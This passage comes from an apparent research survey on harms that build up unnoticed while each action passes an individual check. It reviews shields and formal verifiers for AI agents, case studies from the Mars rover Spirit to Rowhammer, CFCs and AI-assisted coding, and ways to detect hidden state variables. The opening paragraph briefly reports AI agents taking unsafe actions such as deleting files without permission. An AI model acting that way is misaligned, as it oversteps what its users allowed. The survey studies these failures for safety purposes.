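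The increase from 62.9% after four turns to 80% after ten doesn't show that risk builds up. An episode counts as unsafe if it goes wrong at any point, so a longer one has more chances to fail. If the risk were the same at every turn, 62.9% after four turns would imply about 92% after ten. The observed rate is lower, although some episodes ended before the limit. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe episodes from the study, 93 had their first unsafe action within the first two turns. Most of these failures look more like a single bad decision under pressure, such as deleting files without permission, than like the gradual exhaustion of a supplier's patience.

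### Experiments with a verifier in front

Researchers have begun to test formal checks that run before each action, mostly in small simulated worlds. A common form is a shield, which uses a model to calculate the risk of each available action and blocks those above a limit. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The agent with a shield soon earned high rewards and rarely broke the safety rule, while the agent without one also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

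This experiment has a formal model and a verifier that acts on it, which the other studies lack. But the software generates the model directly from the grid world, so the model should contain everything that matters there. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the problem harder by having the shield learn its model from experience. In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations as with a shield that used the true model. The paper measures the learned model's error by comparing its transition probabilities with the true ones. This requires both models to have the same states, so the shield had to learn how likely each outcome was, but not which variables existed.

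*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model's assumptions can fail. The shield starts from a written list of assumptions about its environment. When the environment violates one, the shield detects this and repairs its specification. At the hospital with the strict supplier, the repair would begin on day 80, after deliveries had slowed.

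*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) proves that a controller can apply only permitted actions, no matter how unreliable the source proposing them is. The proof assumes a verifier that decides exactly which actions are permitted, so it offers no protection if the verifier's own model omits something.

Tests on language-model agents are at an earlier stage. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which checks agents' workflows with a formal proof language, reports that no earlier experimental method directly evaluated this kind of verification. Its experiments measure how many tasks the agents solve, not the effects that accumulate over many tasks. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a simpler check that confirms, before a command runs, that the program accepts the options the agent chose. The paper also explains that ordinary tests are a poor substitute for verification because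 a test still passes if the damage lies in a part it doesn't cover. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) checks agents' actions in simulated apps, shops and households, and concludes that this reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions but not plans of 50 to 500 or more. The hospital's 240 rush orders would be far too many to verify as one plan, but a verifier could check them one at a time.

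An experimenter could use the grid-world software to test the hospital's problem directly. They could add a bridge that weakens slightly with each crossing, delete the wear from the generated model, and let the shield approve crossings until the bridge collapses. A second shield whose model includes the wear would show how much of the harm comes from the omission. A second bridge that never weakens would show whether the first shield's records for the two bridges differ before the worn one collapses.

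## Cases from computing, ecology, medicine and software maintenance

None of those experiments combined a slowly filling stock with a check that ignored it, but engineers, chemists and doctors have done so by accident. In each of the six cases below, people approved actions one at a time by some standard, and something the standard left out built up, or seems to have. Three of the cases do not involve AI.

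### A Mars rover that ran out of memory

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and lost normal contact with Earth on 21 January. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, two of its engineers, traces the failure to the way the rover's software handled deleted files.

The Mars rover Spirit saved its pictures and measurements as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The software allowed at most 8,192 of these data files, and the programmers believed the only other limit was the flash memory's capacity. But a commercial file library also used the computer's working memory to hold a map of every directory, and neither limit covered that memory.

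Creating files made the map larger. Deleting a file freed its space in flash but left its entry in the map, and a later file could reuse that entry. The map's size therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, and it shrank only if someone removed a whole directory. The library was supposed to use a fixed amount of memory for the map, but a wrong setting let it keep taking more, 256 kilobytes at a time. On 21 January, a large batch of files recording the rover's movements used up the remaining memory.

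A second wrong setting made the shortage much worse. The software should have blocked the file's creation, but it suspended the task trying to create it. A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer. Each restart rebuilt the map from the contents of the flash memory and filled the working memory again. Spirit restarted over and over, could not shut itself down at night and drained its batteries.

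The controllers first blamed the lost signal on bad weather at the ground station in Australia and did not learn about the restarts for two more days. They regained control with a command that makes the software ignore the flash memory and start with an empty file system. This backup worked because it did not need the old map. The automatic restart was also a kind of backup, but it rebuilt the map every time, so it depended on the thing that had failed, as the hospital's standard orders did.

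The team deleted old files and directories left over from the flight to Mars, erased the flash memory and resumed normal science 15 Martian days after the failure. Controllers also adopted a rule to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. A software update in April 2004 cleared the entries for deleted files at every start. The engineers thought a cap on the map's memory would have been the correct design, but decided against adding one because it might have exposed other behaviour they had no time to test.

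Before the landing, the team rehearsed Mars operations several times without seeing the failure, because the rehearsals created fewer files than the real mission. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a longer rehearsal would have triggered it, and the schedule had no room for one of more than 11 Martian days. Free memory had visibly shrunk during one rehearsal, but nobody analysed those readings, or the ones Spirit sent during its flight, until after the failure. Some of the programmers knew that the library could take extra memory and had planned to investigate, but they had more urgent work. Spirit's shrinking memory was on record for months, unlike the hospital's lost goodwill, and a simple alarm would probably have caught it.

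### Memory chips that disturb their own contents

DRAM, the most common kind of working memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second by reading and rewriting it. In formal models of processors, a read returns a value and leaves the memory unchanged, but in a real chip, opening a row to read it makes the cells in neighboring rows lose charge slightly faster.

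A single read of a memory row drains too little charge from neighbouring rows to matter, and the next refresh restores all of it. But if a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The refresh then makes the error permanent by rewriting the wrong value. In the stock equation, the additions outpace even a very high recovery rate.

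Yoongu Kim and colleagues measured the effect, now called Rowhammer, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). A year later, researchers at Google's Project Zero showed that a program could exploit it to gain control of an operating system's core.

Rowhammer is the case closest to a gatekeeper's failure because it directly undermines formal proofs. Even if a proof contains no mistake, a flipped bit can change memory that a command should leave unchanged under the frame rule. The logic has no variable for the charge remaining in each memory cell.

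In one family of defences, the hardware tracks something close to the missing variable. It counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before the count gets too high. *Chronus* (2025) examines the security of the industry's newest solutions. A safe limit for the count is hard to choose because a chip's susceptibility changes over time, as *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) describes. Researchers are still working on faster ways to measure the threshold, as in *HARE* (2026). *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) identifies inconsistencies between measurements on real chips and studies of the underlying physics.

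*ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes another omitted variable, disturbance that runs along the columns of a chip. The cells in one column belong to many rows, so a defence that refreshes only the adjacent rows would presumably leave most of those rows unprotected.

### A gas that passed its safety tests

Many early refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn, as an alternative. According to the reference publisher Salem Press, a pure sample left laboratory animals unharmed, and commercial production began in December 1930.

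The tests covered what the gas did to people and animals nearby, but not what happened to it after it escaped. Leaking refrigerators added some of it to the air. After the Second World War, spray cans added far more, according to Invention & Technology, because a refrigerator keeps circulating the same gas while a can releases its propellant. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that Americans had bought 2.3 billion of these cans by 1968. Very little of the gas in the air broke down, because CFCs do so only high in the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light is intense enough. They stay in the air for 100 years or more, according to a Macmillan textbook.

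The safety tests had in effect selected for a low recovery rate. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to breathe and nonflammable but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. More tests of the same kind would have made people more confident in CFCs without revealing this problem.

If 1% of the gas drains each year, constant emissions push the stock towards a level equal to 100 years of emissions. After 43 years, the stock is only roughly a third of the way there, so the trouble could still be decades away.

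People measured the buildup of CFCs in the atmosphere before they knew that it mattered. In 1970 the British scientist James Lovelock determined that most of the CFCs released so far were still there. Few people worried, because they thought the gases were safe. The chemist Frank Sherwood Rowland wondered what would become of them. In June 1974 he and Mario Molina proposed that ultraviolet light would split CFCs and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

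Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, signed in the late 1980s. Its phase-out of CFCs has had significant success, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Hypothesis that CFCs damage ozone layer*. But ending emissions does not remove the gas already in the air. If the amount fell by 1% a year, half would remain about 70 years after the last release.

### Endoscopists' skill without AI

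During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. The trials did not measure how well doctors who had used the AI would later perform without it.

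Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

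If the AI caused the fall, it did so through an accumulating loss of skill or attention. Examinations with AI would add to the loss, and unaided practice would presumably reduce it. But the study compares only two averages, so it cannot show whether the loss grew from month to month or appeared all at once.

The study also had no comparison centres that went without AI. After the AI arrived, more of the patients were men, who have adenomas more often, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have adenomas less often. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still significantly associated with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69). They could not rule out a seasonal effect or a trend already under way, two of the alternatives that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination.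 The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial tested whether using AI in colonoscopy left doctors less skilled once it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

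| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would mean a high recovery rate. Their trial supports this only weakly, because they did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase and so can't tell whether there was a loss to recover from. The experienced doctors also got no visible benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. For them, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Since they started at 28.3%, their final rate could plausibly have been anywhere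 between about 23% and 31%. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over almost two years could have hidden a loss.

Nobody has established a remedy. Budzyń and colleagues mention AI that explains its suggestions and techniques that make doctors think before accepting them. Regular days without AI, as in the Polish arrangement, at least let a hospital measure the variable, although they evidently did not prevent the fall in those first three months.

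### Code that stays complicated after the speed has gone

In the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, code became more tangled as AI agents extended it, but the benchmark did not test projects that people maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar projects that did not use Cursor.

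Maintainers normally check one proposed change at a time. In an earlier study that He and colleagues cite, maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes written with a different AI tool, Claude Code. Checking changes individually can easily miss the gradual growth of the whole program's complexity. New code adds to that complexity, and refactoring (simplifying code without changing what it does) reduces it.

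| Average change after adopting Cursor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Number of commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |

The extra speed lasted only the first two months. The warnings and the complexity stayed high throughout the six months the researchers tracked, as a stock with a very low recovery rate would.

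He and colleagues also analyzed how speed, size and quality affect one another from month to month. In this second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from the extra code, and people writing code at the same pace without Cursor might have produced as many. They also found that complexity slows later work. The coefficients imply that a 41.6% rise in complexity would cut the lines added the following month by about a fifth. But complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's boost, so they suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using it.

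The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who had configured Cursor wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them. The results may not apply to companies with stricter reviews, or to the much better models available now. He et al. recommend scheduled refactoring and testing requirements that grow with the code, but did not test either.

### Security flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

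AI can also add to software maintainers' backlogs. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic checks whether findings are real flaws, and by its own figures 94.2% are, but that check does not cover whether anyone has time to repair them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, another 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 193 as awaiting a report. It also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the backlog of valid, unfixed entries grew from about 2,300 to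 over 5,000 in the eight weeks from 8 September, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Some duplicates may be flaws that others have already fixed. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from another partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

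Part of the growth may also come from Anthropic publishing older findings. The flaws existed before the AI found them, so the effect that accumulates is the maintainers' unfinished work. There is little sign of harm from it so far. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws.

Anthropic also had a backlog. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were low-severity flaws.

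### How quickly the stocks drain and how soon people notice

| Case | What builds up | How it drains | When people recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | Working memory taken by the file map | Only if someone removes directories | Days after the failure, 17 days into the stay on Mars |
| Rowhammer | Charge lost from neighbouring cells | Completely, many times a second | 2014, decades after DRAM came into use |
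| CFCs | Gas in the atmosphere | Roughly 1% a year or less | 1974, about 43 years after production began |
| Endoscopy | Lost skill, if the effect is real | Unknown, possibly within months | 2025, from examinations done in 2021–22 |
| Cursor | Complexity and warnings | No clear recovery within six months | 2025, within two years of the first adoptions |
| Security flaws | Reports waiting for a fix | 15 more marked as fixed in eight weeks | Within months, from a public ledger |

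A high recovery rate did not prevent harm in the memory chips, because a program can make a great many reads between two refreshes. It does make the remedy easy, since refreshing a row in time removes the whole accumulated effect. With CFCs, even a complete ban leaves most of the stock in the atmosphere for decades. An alarm that sounds when harm begins would therefore be far more useful for memory chips than for the atmosphere.

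How long people took to notice depended less on the recovery rate than on who was looking. Spirit had been sending readings of its free memory since launch, and Lovelock had measured CFCs four years before Rowland and Molina explained the danger, but nobody used either measurement in a safety check. The backlog of security flaws came to light quickly because Anthropic published the ledger and Garrity kept counting. Looking through measurements that people already collect for other reasons would help reveal stocks like these.

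### What cases chosen for their failures leave out

People can trace a failure to an omitted stock only if they find some evidence of it, so these cases overrepresent stocks that leave a record. The delays in the table have a similar bias. The table cannot include a pollutant that began to accumulate 50 years ago and is still unnoticed, so the true delays are probably longer on average.

The cases also do not show how often omitted stocks cause harm. Both harmless and harmful cases go unrecorded, and nobody knows which gap is larger. Engineers do not write papers about a file map that levelled off at half the available memory, which makes omitted stocks look more dangerous than they are. On the other hand, a hospital that loses a supplier may blame the supplier's management and never discover that its own rush orders contributed.

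A better estimate requires researchers to choose the systems before they know which ones failed. He et al. chose projects because they had adopted Cursor, and found a lasting rise in code complexity. Pedersen et al. enrolled doctors in advance and found no overall loss of skill: of the six experienced doctors, three did worse after the AI phase and three did better, about what chance would produce. The two studies measured things too different to average into a rate, but either design would work for AI agents behind a gatekeeper.

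None of the cases had a verifier that proved each action safe before it happened. They relied on tests, laboratory experiments and human reviewers, and a formal proof might have done better in some cases and no better in others. Spirit's programmers had a rule that no software could take more memory after start-up, but they didn't enforce it on the commercial library as they did on their own code. Trying to prove that all the software followed this rule would have failed at the library and exposed the fault before launch. A proof that CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable would have succeeded without revealing that they damage the ozone layer.

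## Tests of ways to find omitted variables

The hospital can protect its supplier's goodwill only after somebody realises that goodwill matters. To find a missing variable, people can search existing records, run experiments, watch the system for longer, or ask those who know it well. Researchers have tested all four methods, but mostly on hidden variables that leave some trace early, whereas the strict supplier's goodwill leaves no trace in the tracked record until day 80.

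### Checking whether the past still matters

A complete set of state variables has the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, knowing the past doesn't improve predictions of the future. If the past does help, the present state is missing something. Suppose the hospital compares days with the same stock on the shelves, spending and delivery times, and finds that the next deliveries were slower after a week of heavy rush ordering. Something missing from the model must have carried the effect of those orders forward.

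Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. One algorithm learns to predict the next state from the present one, and another learns to guess the previous state from the present one. If the present state is complete, the errors of the two are unrelated. Let S(t) be the recorded state at time t and X(t) the state together with the action taken. The test checks whether the average of

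[g(S(t+1)) − ĝ(X(t))] × [h(X(t−1)) − ĥ(X(t))]

is close to zero, where ĝ and ĥ are the two algorithms' predictions. The functions g and h are waves with randomly chosen frequencies, so the test can notice a change in the spread of outcomes as well as in their average. In theory the result stays at zero for a complete state even if only one of the two algorithms predicts correctly.

If a state fails the test, researchers can add the previous time step to it and test again. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The test rejected states that covered one, two or three hours and accepted four. Of the ten lengths they tried, four hours also produced the treatment rule with the best estimated results. But the p-value at four hours was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so older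 history may matter too. Ye (2024) points out in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* that errors accumulate over repeated tests and can lead to the wrong length even with a lot of data, and proposes a procedure that avoids this.

Shi and colleagues also tried the test on a simulated game with a hidden state. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and a player who listens hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. The latest sound is an incomplete state because earlier sounds also help locate the tiger. At a significance level of 0.1, the test detected this in well over half of the simulated data sets under almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the test's false alarm rate was close to the significance level.

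The argument that the test can find hidden states assumes faithfulness, which means that causal links in the system show up as statistical links in the data. The strict supplier violates this assumption. Before day 80, the hospital's past orders do not improve a forecast of deliveries, so the incomplete model passes the test.

The test works poorly even after day 80. Once deliveries are slow, the model can predict today's slow delivery from yesterday's, because it already tracks delivery times. Only the day deliveries become slow provides evidence about the effect of old orders, and a single hospital has one such day. Records from a hundred hospitals might reveal the pattern, but the test would have to include orders from much earlier. If 2% of the lost goodwill returns each day, the last ten days account for only 18% of the loss from steady ordering. Covering 90% takes 114 days of orders.

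*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to data with many variables. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of prediction error that disappears when a model is also given the two previous observations. Mysore tested it on simulated control tasks by adding noise that persisted from step to step. The score should have risen as the noise became more persistent, but it rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and training method and fell in 8. In the 8 where it fell, the first stage of the calculation was flexible enough to fit the noise, which left nothing for the second stage to detect.

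The score also depends on how the data was gathered. Mysore hid the velocities from an agent that balances a pole on a cart. The score was 0.42 when a trained agent produced the data, but only 0.002 when the actions were random. The check was useful with the trained agent's data, because letting the agent also see the two previous positions raised its result from 43 points to a perfect 500.

History can also improve a forecast simply because the original model was poor. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes a control for this. Researchers train two equally powerful models to correct the forecast, one from the present alone and one from the present and the past, and compare them on new data. Only the second model's improvement over the first is evidence of a missing variable.

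None of these checks identifies what is missing. In *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) give a proven procedure for constructing the smallest complete state from recorded variables, but it requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. A hospital could not use this procedure to discover that its model omits goodwill, because it would already need to know about goodwill to have such a graph.

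A world model may not use the history even when it contains the answer. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. The screen and the next action are identical within each pair, but earlier steps left the phone in different states, so the outcomes differ. For example, a paste command inserts whatever the user last copied, which the screen may not show. Given only the screen and the action, a model has to make the same prediction for both situations, so all three world models tested got no pairs right. With the full history, they got 5% to 16% right. Adding a model that recovered the hidden state from the history raised this to between 60% and 77%, but Liu and colleagues had trained that model on labelled examples of the four kinds of hidden state they chose.

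People's decisions may reveal a stock that has not yet affected anything else. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from cases in which people act differently in the same recorded state, perhaps because they know something that the record omits. For example, an experienced buyer who placed a rush order one morning might not place one on another morning with the same inventory, because the dispatcher sounded fed up on the phone. This test could work with the strict supplier well before day 80, since the buyer's choices depend on goodwill even while deliveries do not. However, her choices might also differ just because she is inconsistent. The hospital also loses this information when it hands the ordering to an agent that uses only the tracked variables.

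### Letting AI agents experiment

Someone who can intervene in a system can gather more evidence about it than someone who only has records. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether AI agents can work out what a system contains by experimenting on it. They generated 80 simulated systems in 20 fields, including chemical reactions, ecosystems and networks. Each system came from a private random seed, so no model could have seen its equations in training. Each of nine language models investigated every system once.

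An agent received a short description of the system, a list of signals it could measure and a budget. In a typical ecosystem with a budget of 243 units, a standard run used 2 units. The agent could use more units to choose the starting populations, add animals suddenly, hold a population fixed, change the supply of nutrients or run the system for three times as long. It could also use 15 units to read the exact value of one hidden state at one moment. The agent then wrote a model as a short program, and the benchmark's software estimated the coefficients.

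Ji and colleagues scored the final model on three groups of experiments the agent never saw: conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions (some unavailable to the agent), and much longer runs, often ten times the standard length. For the 64 systems without randomness, an agent succeeded if its average error on the worst group was below a tenth of the system's own variation.

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT solved 39, while neural networks and older equation-finding methods together solved 14. Running GPT cost about $12 per system.

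In most of the failed attempts, the agent had collected enough data. In 268 of the 490 failures, the true equations with unknown coefficients would have passed the hidden tests when fitted to the agent's data. In another 180, they would have passed if the fitting software had started its search from the correct coefficients. In the remaining 42, the experiments were inadequate. Ji and colleagues also swapped data between agents. GPT's model structures passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data, while the failing agents' structures passed in 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT's data.

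Systems with hidden states were much harder for the agents, but only partly because the states were hidden. Ji and colleagues retested four of the agents on 18 of these systems, with every hidden state recorded as an ordinary signal.

| Systems that change over time, excluding networks | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden states, nine agents | 135 | 71% |
| At least one hidden state, nine agents | 189 | 23% |
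| No hidden states, four agents | 60 | 75% |
| 18 systems with their states hidden, the same four agents | 72 | 11% |
| The same 18 systems with every state recorded, the same four agents | 72 | 24% |

Even when every variable was recorded, 55 of the 72 attempts failed. The agents could see each variable but wrote the wrong equations for how it changed. When the states were hidden, the nine agents produced 162 final models across the 18 systems, and 69 of those models had the right number of hidden states. Models with the right number succeeded no more often than the rest (8 of 69, against 11 of 93).

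This pass mark is stricter than the hospital needs. A manager who knew that rush orders were using something up, but had the equation wrong, could still phone the dispatcher or limit the orders. The 69 of 162 is more relevant for that purpose, but it isn't reassuring, because the agents had a lot of help. They knew that they might not be measuring everything, and the list of things they could buy included readings of hidden states. They could also find out how many hidden states there were, since a request for one that didn't exist came back empty. The hospital's agent has no list that offers a reading of goodwill.

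The systems most like the hospital's were among the hardest. In the ecosystems, two populations live on two hidden stores of resources, and agents succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts. In the reservoir systems, which exchange material with hidden stores, they succeeded in 1 of 36. GPT used 18 experiments and seven readings of hidden states to build its successful ecosystem model. The model predicted the results of the hidden tests well enough to pass, although it was wrong about which population depleted which store.

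Good agreement with short experiments was a poor guide to a model's accuracy elsewhere. Of the 321 working models that failed on systems without randomness, about half reproduced the purchased data closely. Of the 321, 145 did worst on long runs and 154 did worst under conditions outside the ordinary range. In one ecosystem, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126 because the new version let a population grow without limit under conditions the agent had never tried.

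When two systems shared part of their mechanism, agents that already had a correct model of the first solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. A buyer who has seen one supplier lose patience might likewise know to watch for this in another.

Every experiment in Unsatz restarts the system, so an agent can exhaust an ecosystem and have it restored for the next run. The hospital can't reset its only supplier, who will remember the experiment. Many of the hidden states in Unsatz also affect the measured signals from the beginning. But some of the mechanical systems have an effect that appears only outside the ordinary range, much like the strict supplier's threshold, and an agent has to push the system that far to see it.

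An agent that experiments to improve its performance may discard variables it discovers. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose actions that expose hidden factors, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier. The agent keeps only the variables that directly affect its reward and the variables that directly affect those. This makes learning more efficient, but if the farm's agent were rewarded for crops, it would never keep phosphorus in the lake. The formal definition would also exclude goodwill, which is one step too far from the reward because it affects delivery times, which affect inventory, which affects the reward.

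### Watching for longer

Companies that run websites usually test a change on a random group of users for a short time, which misses anything that users learn slowly. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang (2015) described in *Focusing on the Long-term* how Google found such an effect in its search advertising. Showing more advertisements brings in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. The short tests left out this change in people's willingness to click.

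To measure what users learn from advertisements, one experiment showed two random groups different advertisements for a long period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned earlier. A second design measured this learning continuously. One group saw the changed advertisements every day, while each day a new random group saw them for that day only, so the two groups differed only in their past exposure.

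The quality of the advertisements that people had already seen or clicked on drove the effect. Hohnhold and colleagues used this finding to predict the long-term change from measurements available in a short test, so they were in effect tracking a variable that had been omitted. Google then halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search.

The design detects anything that carries over and affects the measured outcome, even if the researchers can't name it, but it needs many separate users and an effect that appears during the study. Google could identify users only by their browser cookies. People who deleted theirs dropped out of the long-exposure group, which made the effect look smaller than it was.

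A chain of hospitals could copy the design. Suppose it has 40 suppliers, places three rush orders a day with 20 of them chosen at random and uses only standard orders with the rest. If every supplier lost patience at 60 units, all 20 would slow down together on day 80. Real suppliers presumably differ. If their thresholds were spread evenly from 30 to 90, the least patient would slow down around day 26, and about half would have done so by day 80. The chain would see the first slowdowns while most of its suppliers were still delivering on time, and because it chose the 20 at random, it could attribute the slowdowns to the rush orders.

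Researchers can't compare a changed system with an unchanged one when everyone shares a single stock. There was no second atmosphere without CFCs, for example. Ecologists can sometimes make this comparison using separate lakes. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to one lake over three years while they monitored a neighbouring lake. The bass ate smaller fish, which changed the whole food web. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signs appeared in the lake with added bass more than a year before the change was complete. These included growing variance and slower recovery from disturbances, which climate scientists also look for.

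A later experiment tested whether such a warning comes early enough to act on. In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017) fertilised a lake until its measurements crossed limits they had set in advance, then stopped. The algae soon fell to about the level of an unfertilised lake. Another lake, which they kept fertilising, had a large bloom.

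In both experiments the researchers knew what was causing the lake to change and which variables to watch. Warnings have been less reliable without that knowledge. In *Do Early Warning Indicators Consistently Predict Nonlinear Change in Long-term Ecological Data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) examined 126 long-term data sets on freshwater and marine life. In only about one case in ten did an abrupt change follow a warning. About half the cases were false alarms, and the rest were abrupt changes that came without a warning.

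Studies of past collapses can make the method look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at those that collapsed, they found apparent warning signs too often, although nothing had been building up. The method can also miss a real build-up that shows no slowing before the threshold, such as the hospital's lost goodwill.

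### Asking people who might know

The dispatcher could have told the hospital about goodwill on the first day if anyone had asked. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for choosing which questions an agent should ask. The agent has a list of features of its surroundings and can predict which ones each plan would change, but it doesn't know which changes people would mind. It first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about, then asks about the features that matter most to its choice of plan.

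Suppose the hospital's agent could save $600 a month by moving deliveries to the evening, $400 by changing the brand of gloves and $900 by doing both. It may ask about only one change and must avoid the other. If it asks about the brand, the worst case is that people object to a new brand but would have accepted evening deliveries, so the hospital misses $600 in savings. If it asks about evening deliveries, the worst case is a missed saving of $400, so it asks about those.

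An agent that uses this method asks few questions and ignores features that none of its good plans would change. But it can ask only about features on its list. If goodwill is not on it, the agent believes that its rush orders change only inventory, spending and delivery times, so it sees no reason to ask. The method would have helped a hospital that tracked goodwill but had not decided how much to value it.

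Other methods let people object to what an agent does, so the agent needs no prior idea of what could go wrong. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have a simulated robot choose when to ask for feedback and in what form, such as approval, a correction or a demonstration. This works for their example of a robot that might break a vase, because a person who sees the vase can object at once. They define side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" and assume that people's feedback is accurate. A hospital manager who reviewed rush orders one at a time would approve each of them, and the agent would learn that rush orders are harmless even if the harm accumulates over many orders.

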